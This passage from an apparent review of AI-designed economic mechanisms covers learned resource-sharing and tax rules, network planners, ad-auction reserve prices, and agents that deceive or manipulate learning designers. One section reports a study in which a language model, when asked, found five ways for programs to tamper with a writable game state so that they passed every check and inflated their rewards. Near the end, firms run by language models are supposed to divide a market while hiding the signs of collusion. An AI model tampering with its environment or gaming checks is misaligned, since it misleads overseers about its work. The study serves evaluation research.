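The learned rule also excluded players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which gave them something to return. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was large and favoured reliable players when it was small.

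Koster and colleagues turned this last pattern into a rule that people can understand by setting w = (R/200)²². The high exponent keeps division almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round gets less than 0.1 units from a pool of 150, about 4 from a pool of 180 and about 15 from a pool of 190. Excluded players therefore get enough units to take part properly again once the others have rebuilt the pool.

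In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, the simple rule and the learned one produced similar earnings, and both beat proportional division. Simulations had given the same result beforehand, although the simulated players had not been trained on any games under the new rule. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, the designer, retrained on all the games so far, earned players somewhat more than the simple rule did. But the designer's outcomes were less equal, and players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand and preferred to play under it again. Oin and colleagues tested their similar mixed rule only in simulation.

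### Designed taxes and designed networks

The AI Economist's developers ran a test with people in 2020, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each session, groups of four played four five-minute games of a simplified Gather-Trade-Build, one each with no tax, US federal rates, the Saez tax and a learned schedule, in random order. The learned schedule was fixed and came from the simulations without retraining. The developers changed only its income brackets, which they divided by three because people produced less than the simulated agents.

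In 51 games with 58 people, the learned schedule scored significantly higher on equality times productivity than no taxes, but about the same as the Saez tax. In a second batch of 60 games, it produced significantly higher income-weighted welfare than all three alternatives. The developers had removed 14 games in which total output was below 1,000 coins, citing connection problems or a lack of real participation. Because output is part of the score, this cut-off could have favored a tax that discouraged work.

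The human version also left out trading, because the developers found no interface that people could use easily. The test therefore could not show whether trade undermines the Saez formula among people, as it did in the later simulations. People also blocked one another's access to materials and trapped other players in corners, which the simulated agents had not learned to do.

A designer can also change who interacts with whom. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, placed 16 people on a network for 15 rounds. A player who cooperates pays 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains 0.1. Defecting costs nothing. After each round, a planner recommends making or breaking certain links, and the players concerned can accept or refuse. About 70% of players cooperated at the start under all four planners. By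 the last round, the rates had diverged:

| Planner | People | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes the network | 176 | 42.8% |
| Recommends random changes | 208 | 57.0% |
| Separates defectors from cooperators | 176 | 61.2% |
| Learned by reinforcement | 208 | 77.7% |

The learned planner almost always linked cooperators with each other and broke links between defectors. It moved defectors to the edge of the network rather than isolating them, so they had few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperative. Early in the game it often linked defectors to cooperators, but later it increasingly cut those links.

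McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that follows the same pattern. For example, it recommends cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. With 224 new participants, this rule did as well as the neural network. The researchers also used two other planners to test whether people cooperated merely because they had many links. One matched the learned planner's number of links without regard to who cooperated, and the other created as many links as possible. Cooperation fell under both, so the choice of links mattered.

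### Whether people had time to exploit the rules

All these experiments paid people according to their results, but none gave them long to study a rule:

| Test | Experience with one rule | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on a rule | 10 rounds | Up to £8 for 20–30 minutes |
| Common pool, first three experiments | Up to 40 rounds | About £15 an hour |
| Common pool, fourth experiment | Three games of about 27 rounds each | About £15 an hour |
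| Taxes | One five-minute game per session | About $11 for 30 minutes |
| Network links | 15 rounds | About $12 for 27 minutes |

The fourth common-pool experiment provides the best evidence on what happens as players gain experience. Eighty groups each played three games in a row, with half the groups under the learned rule and half under proportional division. Earnings under the learned rule rose from the first game to the third, with no sign that players were learning to exploit the rule. Earnings under proportional division fell, even though players had received extra instructions explaining how much each could keep without shrinking the pool.

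That is still only about 80 rounds, and the instructions for the learned rule stated its aim but not how it worked. The simple rule, which Koster and colleagues did explain to players, has an obvious weakness, because it protects the pool against a free-rider only if the others refuse to make up the loss. When the pool is full, everyone gets 50 units, even a player who has just returned nothing. If the other three return 48 units each, the pool refills and the fourth can keep all 50 in every round. If they return only 36 each, the pool drops to about 151 and the free-rider gets almost nothing in the next round.

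In the network experiment, defectors under the learned planner never earned less on average than cooperators, yet most people kept cooperating. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform probably played a part. A reinforcement learner rewarded only with its own earnings would have neither reason to cooperate. The experiment also lasted only 15 rounds, so it can't show whether people would keep cooperating after months of seeing defectors do better.

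In these experiments, the rules change while the game and the stakes stay the same, so researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to the rules. Businesses that spend money in a market every day have far more time and reason to study its rules than participants in an experiment do, but researchers have less control over what else changes.

### Simulated advertisers at Baidu

Few published live trials of learned tolls, driver subsidies or electricity tariffs report how participants later adapted. Search advertising offers more evidence, because search engines run auctions constantly and can record every bid. Advertisers bid for a place beside the search results and pay when someone clicks. In the usual auction, each advertiser pays roughly the lowest amount that would have kept its place. A reserve price is a minimum bid. It raises revenue when competition is weak but leaves the place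 empty if nobody bids enough.

Suppose a single advertiser's bids are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1. With a reserve price of 50 cents, the seller makes a sale half the time and earns 25 cents on average, more than with any other fixed price. This calculation assumes the bids stay the same after the seller introduces the reserve. If the advertiser halves all its bids and the seller repeats the calculation, the reserve falls to 25 cents.

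In *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2017) studied this problem using eight months of bids from Baidu, China's largest search engine. They chose 400 search terms for which at most three advertisers supplied at least 80% of the revenue, because reserve prices matter little when many advertisers compete. For each major advertiser, they trained a neural network to predict the next day's bids from its recent bids and results, such as its clicks and payments. A search algorithm then looked several steps ahead and chose whether to lower each advertiser's reserve price by 5%, raise it by 5% or keep it the same.

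Over 120 simulated days, this method earned more than Baidu's existing reserve prices and every other method tested. The fixed reserve price that would have been best if bids had stayed the same did very well on the first day. Its revenue dropped steeply as the simulated advertisers adjusted their bids, and leveled off after about two weeks. A company that judged this reserve price by its first day would have greatly overestimated its value.

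These results all come from simulation. Baidu's real advertisers had faced only moderate reserve prices, so the training data contained no examples of how advertisers respond to aggressive ones. The networks also predict bids from recent results alone, so they cannot represent an advertiser that bids low today to get a lower reserve price next month. Revenue could plausibly fall after the first day with real advertisers too, but the size and timing of the simulated fall come from the model.

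### Live auctions at Yahoo! and Lazada

In *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) tested new reserve prices in Yahoo!'s live auctions. They calculated the prices using the theory of revenue-maximising auctions, adapted to search advertising, rather than a learning algorithm. A randomly selected treatment group got the new reserves and a control group kept the old ones, according to their description quoted in the blog post *Reserve prices in ad auctions* (2010). Revenue rose substantially, a finding they later published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023).

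Random selection makes it unlikely that a general rise in demand for advertising explains the difference. Shen and colleagues object that the test leaves the long-term performance of such auctions unclear. This matters because the first-day gain in their own simulation was short-lived.

The online shopping company Lazada has put an automatically computed reserve price into regular use. Li (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Price Design for Lazada Sponsored Search*, describes a system that decides for every search whether an advertisement is worth showing. It maximises advertising revenue subject to three limits: a minimum average click rate, a minimum average value of sales and a maximum number of advertisements. Each limit has a price, λ, which shows how much revenue the company would gain if it relaxed that limit slightly. The reserve price per click for search i is

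rᵢ = [λ₁(target click rate − click rateᵢ) + λ₂(target sales − salesᵢ) + λ₃] / click rateᵢ.

Advertisers therefore have to bid more for an advertisement that shoppers are unlikely to click or buy from. For example, if λ₁ is $2, λ₂ is zero, λ₃ is one cent and the target click rate is 5%, the reserve for an advertisement with a 4% click rate is 75 cents. The reserve for one with a 6% click rate is negative, so any bid is high enough.

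Li argues that advertisers have no reason to bid below what a click is worth to them, because the formula does not use their own bids. On this argument, a low bid today cannot lower the reserve tomorrow, as it can when the seller sets the reserve from each advertiser's past bids. This is slightly too strong, because the system calculates the λ values from records that include the expected revenue of each search, which depends on the winning bid. One small advertiser has almost no influence on averages over billions of searches, but a very large one, or many that change their bids together, could move the reserve.

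Li reports that live-traffic tests favored the system over the previous one, and that Lazada then adopted it fully. Full adoption removed the control group, which makes it harder to tell how much of any later change in bids the reserve prices caused.

The companies or their employees took part in these studies. Schwarz worked at Yahoo! Labs, several of Shen's co-authors at Baidu, and Li at Lazada. Outsiders could hardly have run such tests, but the companies also chose what to measure, and Yahoo! and Baidu mainly measured revenue. A search engine's revenue can rise simply because advertisers pay more, so higher revenue isn't evidence of higher social welfare.

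Even a randomised test can mislead if the treatment affects bidders outside it. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) compares two ways of giving each bidder its own reserve price. With lazy reserves, the seller finds the highest bidder and then checks whether that bid meets the bidder's reserve. With eager reserves, the seller removes everyone who bid below their own reserve and then picks the highest remaining bidder. Eager reserves always lead to higher welfare, because a suitable runner-up can win if the top bidder falls short. But finding the best eager reserves is NP-complete, and a simple live test of eager reserves leads to wrong conclusions.

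For example, suppose A bids 10 and B bids 9 in an auction where both have a reserve of 1. A wins and pays 9. The seller then tests a reserve of 9.5 for each bidder separately. Raising only A's reserve increases revenue to 9.5. Raising only B's removes B from the auction, so A pays its own reserve of 1 and revenue falls by 8. The seller would conclude that raising B's reserve is very harmful, but it costs nothing if A's reserve is already 9.5, because A then pays 9.5 whether or not B is in the auction.

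## Agents that exploit the designer

Any designer that learns from its agents' behaviour gives them a reason to behave differently, because their behaviour determines which rule comes next. For example, an advertiser may bid low this month, giving up clicks, to get a lower reserve price next month.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to do a task in each of 100 rounds. The task is worth 10 to the designer and costs the agent 2, but the designer does not know the cost. The designer offers to pay 1 in the first round, raises the offer by 1 each round until the agent accepts, and then keeps it the same for the remaining rounds. This scheme can fail because of an outdated prediction, a loophole or manipulation, and each needs a different fix.

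### Stale predictions, loopholes and manipulation

Suppose the designer's records come from a time when offers varied at random. The agent accepted every offer of 3 or more, since refusing gained it nothing. The designer concludes that offers under its new scheme will settle at 3. The records are accurate, but the conclusion is wrong because a refusal now raises the next offer. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one economic policy can break down under another because people adjust to the change. A designer can reduce the error by estimating the agent's objective, which here includes a cost of 2, and recalculating its best behaviour under the new rule.

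*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls optimisation against past behaviour "self-undermining", because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the more reason other agents have to abandon it. This position paper does not measure the effect, but the simulated advertisers at Baidu did abandon their old bidding pattern when they faced the reserve price that best fitted it.

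An agent can exploit a loophole even if the designer never changes the rule. If the designer pays agents for accepting the task and doesn't check the work, an agent can take the payment of 3, do nothing and gain 3 per round instead of 1. The designer then loses 3 per round instead of gaining 7. To prevent this, the designer has to pay for something else, such as finished work. A better estimate of the agent's cost would not help. The high earners who timed their income to lower their taxes also used a loophole.

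An agent manipulates the designer when it gives up reward under the current rule to get a better rule later. Manipulation differs from exploiting a loophole in how the agent would respond if the designer promised never to change the rule again. An agent that exploits a loophole to collect pay for no work would carry on, while an agent that refuses a payment of 3 in the hope of getting 8 would accept the 3 at once.

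### What holding out is worth

An agent that holds out for 8 starts work five rounds later than one that accepts 3, but it gains 6 in each of 93 rounds instead of 1 in each of 98.

| Offer accepted | Rounds worked | Agent's total | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 | 98 | 686 |
| 5 | 96 | 288 | 480 |
| 8 | 93 | 558 | 186 |
| 9 | 92 | 644 | 92 |

When an agent holds out for 8 instead of accepting 3, the designer loses 500. Only 40 of this is lost work, and the other 460 goes to the agent. If the designer never offers more than 9, a patient agent does best by waiting for 9.

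A regret bound gives the designer little protection, because regret is calculated with the designer's actual offers held fixed. Always accepting those offers would have earned the agent 572 instead of 558, so its regret from holding out for 8 is only 14. This calculation does not account for how accepting earlier would have kept the offers low.

The designer also cannot detect the manipulation from its records, because an agent that holds out for 8 behaves exactly like an honest one whose cost is 7.5.

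### Imitating an agent with other payoffs

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader that tries to learn a follower's payoffs from its responses and then commits to the best strategy against those payoffs. The follower can respond as if it had different payoffs, but it must continue to do so after the leader commits.

In one example, a ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher's payoffs depend on black-market prices and are equally likely to be type A or type B. A type A poacher gains three times as much as a type B poacher from a successful attack on area 1. Against type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 0.5 on average and the poacher 0. Against type B, the ranger does best by splitting patrols evenly, which gives the ranger 0.

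A type A poacher that imitates type B therefore gets the even split. It attacks area 1 and earns 1 instead of 0, while the ranger's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more often than area 2. Type B is indifferent between the areas under the even split, so this change leads it to attack area 2, which lowers the ranger's expected utility against type B by about 0.005. A type A poacher imitating type B would then have to attack area 2 too, where it expects to lose 1/3, so it stops pretending. The ranger averages 0.2475 over the two types, compared with 0.25 if poachers never lied and 0 if the ranger ignored the deception.

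Gan and colleagues call such a plan a policy. It works like a menu, with one strategy for each type the follower might claim to be. A menu that makes honesty optimal always exists, because the leader can play the same strategy against every type. Finding the best menu is NP-hard, and so is finding a reasonably close one. Unless P equals NP, the share of the best value that an efficient algorithm can guarantee falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of types. The problem becomes manageable if there are only a few types, or if the leader insists on honest reports and may choose at random among several strategies for each report.

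Gan and colleagues show that in one game, a leader that ignores a follower's deception gets an arbitrarily small payoff, while a leader that anticipates it gets 0.5. But deception can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower that convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation can get the leader to commit to cooperating, and both then do better than under mutual defection.

### How much a manipulator can take

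Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out exactly which outcomes a follower can bring about by faking its payoffs. Let u(x, j) be the leader's payoff when it commits to strategy x and the follower replies with action j. The follower can bring about the pair (x, j) if and only if

u(x, j) ≥ M, where M = max over y of min over k of u(y, k).

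M is the leader's maximin value, the most that it can guarantee itself against the worst possible reply.

To bring about (x, j), the follower behaves as if it would answer every other commitment with the action that hurts the leader most. The leader then expects at most M from any other commitment, so it will accept x if x gives it at least M. If x gives it less, the leader can switch to its safest strategy and get M. The proof also shows that the follower can achieve the same result while acting consistently with a single payoff table, so a leader that checks the replies for contradictions will find none. The follower can compute such a table efficiently.

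M limits the damage, but M may be very low. In the ranger's game, M is about −0.0025, so the poacher's deception reduced the ranger's payoff almost to M. In the task example, M is zero because an agent that refuses every offer leaves the designer with nothing.

These calculations require the follower to know the leader's payoffs. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, show that a follower without this knowledge can learn what it needs by reporting invented payoffs and observing how the leader responds. For example, a follower that claims it will always play action j learns which strategies are best for the leader against j. The number of reports needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

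The result assumes that the leader treats every report as coming from a new follower. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic for online platforms, where one person can cheaply open many accounts. A designer that can link the accounts, or charge for opening them, makes the search harder. Chen and colleagues also assume that the follower can ask about a particular equilibrium when the leader has several equally good choices. They leave open the case where the follower cannot do this.

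Manipulation is also worthwhile only if the agent's behaviour influences the rule enough, and the agent stays long enough, to recover what it gives up. This is easy in the task example, where the agent's behaviour alone determines its future pay.

### Learning rules that cause endless mistakes

Agents can defeat a design without planning to. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that accepts or rejects a sequence of applicants, each of whom can change some of their features to improve their chances. For instance, a loan applicant might open or close credit cards. The decision-maker's rule is called a classifier, and one of the available classifiers would judge everyone correctly if all applicants made their best move.

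The applicants instead follow standard learning rules. One is ε-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best record and occasionally picks at random. Another is Multiplicative Weights, which makes options with better records exponentially more likely. Shao and colleagues construct a case with only two classifiers in which the number of mistakes grows without limit under the usual settings of these rules. Even after the decision-maker adopts the correct classifier, some deserving applicants move to the wrong features, and the classifier rejects them.

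The total number of mistakes can grow without limit even as the error rate falls. Suppose that applicants have three options and explore with probability 1/√t in round t, so that they pick a particular wrong option with probability at least 1/(3√t). If each such choice caused a mistake, this minimum would add up to about 667 mistakes in a million rounds and 6,667 in a hundred million. The error rate would fall from 0.07% to 0.007%. The result matters most where each mistake does serious harm, as it does to a rejected applicant.

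Hiding the current classifier from applicants can lead to more mistakes. Shao and colleagues also consider applicants who see only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each step back in time multiplies the weight by γ. These applicants keep responding to the old classifiers for roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds after the decision-maker finds the right one, which in some cases multiplies the number of mistakes by about the same factor.

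### Altering the environment itself

Some loopholes are in the software that runs the environment, not in the rule. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models write programs that control ten agents in Cleanup and Gathering, a similar apple-collecting game. Each program chooses actions using access to the running environment, which it is only supposed to read but can also change.

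Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to exploit this, and it found five. The resulting programs passed every automatic check and raised the attacking agent's reward by up to 59 times. The scores meant to measure the group's welfare also improved, so a designer that watched only those scores would have mistaken the attack for a success.

Gallego found no such tampering in the main experiments, which asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write good policies. The study therefore shows that a model can find these exploits when asked, but not whether it would do so without being asked. Repeated selection for high reward could favour a program that happened to contain an exploit, whatever the prompt.

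The designer can repair this by giving each program a read-only copy of the state and computing rewards from a protected original. Copying takes fairly little computing time, and the programs can still read everything they need to plan. The repair doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the rule as written, and a designer of a real market rarely controls everything that participants can alter.

### Updating slowly

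Manipulation loses its appeal if the reward for it comes late enough. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider an agent that knows the designer's algorithm and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round. If the designer waits D rounds before using an observation, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, today's action can change the agent's discounted future reward by at most

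γ^D / (1 − γ).

The agent will not give up more than this amount in the current round. To keep the amount below 0.1, the formula gives a delay of 47 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 691 rounds for γ = 0.99.

These delays are long enough for any game, but a particular game may need shorter ones. In the task example, the designer could raise its offer only after a set number of refusals and never offer more than 9. The next table gives the designer's total if the agent plays its best response.

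| Refusals before each increase | Agent with γ = 0.9 | Agent that values all rounds equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 92 |
| 7 | 602 | 44 |
| 26 | 336 | 336 |

Waiting for seven refusals makes the impatient agent accept 3, but the patient one still refuses anything below 9 and starts work much later. Waiting for 26 refusals makes both accept 3, but 52 rounds pass without any work. The right delay depends on the agent's patience, which the designer may not know.

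The delay matters less in longer relationships. For a seller that sets prices without knowing demand, Haghtalab and colleagues give a method whose total loss over T rounds grows roughly as √T + 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor. The agent's patience therefore adds a fixed amount to the loss instead of multiplying it. A version for unknown γ has a larger loss. Neither version helps against an agent that does not discount, because 1/(1 − γ) is then infinite.

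Slow updates also help when applicants respond to old classifiers. Shao and colleagues change the classifier only after a fixed number of mistakes, 12 for γ = 0.9 and 111 for γ = 0.99. By then, the applicants are responding mainly to the current classifier. Waiting this long multiplies the guaranteed limit on mistakes by the same number.

### Committing to a limit or planning for the worst

The designer could also promise never to offer more than 5. An agent with a cost of 2 then does best by accepting 5, and the designer earns 480 instead of the 186 it would get if the agent held out for 8. But the designer loses every agent whose cost really is 7.5, and with it the 186 it would have earned if that agent had accepted 8. The designer still earns more overall with the limit as long as these agents make up less than about 61% of those that would otherwise hold out for 8. The promise must also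 be credible, since a designer that gives in after a few refusals teaches agents to refuse.

Planning for the worst response is safer, but it can lose the designer as much as manipulation would. A designer that maximises its guaranteed payoff gets M, which is also the least a manipulator can leave it with. In the ranger's game, that strategy guarantees about −0.0025, while the menu that anticipates deception earns 0.2475 on average. Worst-case planning is attractive mainly when M is already close to the payoff the designer hopes for, or when the designer has no idea which types of agent it faces. A menu does better when the designer can list the types, but the hardness result limits how long that list can be.

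### Training against varied learners

A designer that trains in simulation can train with many kinds of agent, as Huang and colleagues did for steering. The drawback is that the resulting plan is cautious, and if it allows for slow learners, it pays fast learners more than necessary.

Varying the simulated agents helps against manipulation only if some of them account for how the designer will respond to them. The imitation players in DeepMind's experiments, for example, could not learn to hold out for a different rule. A designer trained on such players could adopt the raise-by-1 scheme, and its weakness might appear only after launch.

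Trivedi and colleagues call for evaluations in which the other participants adapt strategically to the system under test. They judge that no existing evaluation meets all their requirements. They also point out that the result of such an evaluation depends on which learners the evaluator includes, how those learners update and how far ahead they reason. A system that scores well against the included learners may still do poorly against other kinds.

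### When agents act together

The theorems on imitation concern one follower at a time, but several agents can also work together against a designer. By early 2025, researchers had tested learned incentives mostly on simple reinforcement learners and rarely on language-model agents. In 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had some success using escalating fines against firms run by language models, as did Garra using charges for expected damages.

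Each experiment used a fixed penalty rule that firms could exploit. The fines depend on particular signs in market data, such as simultaneous changes in output, so firms that learned to divide the market without those signs would escape them. Charging firms for the overcharge itself avoids this problem, but the regulator must then know the competitive price, which depends on the firms' costs. A firm that could pass itself off as a high-cost producer would pay less, much as the agent with a cost of 2 gains by behaving as if its cost were 7.5.
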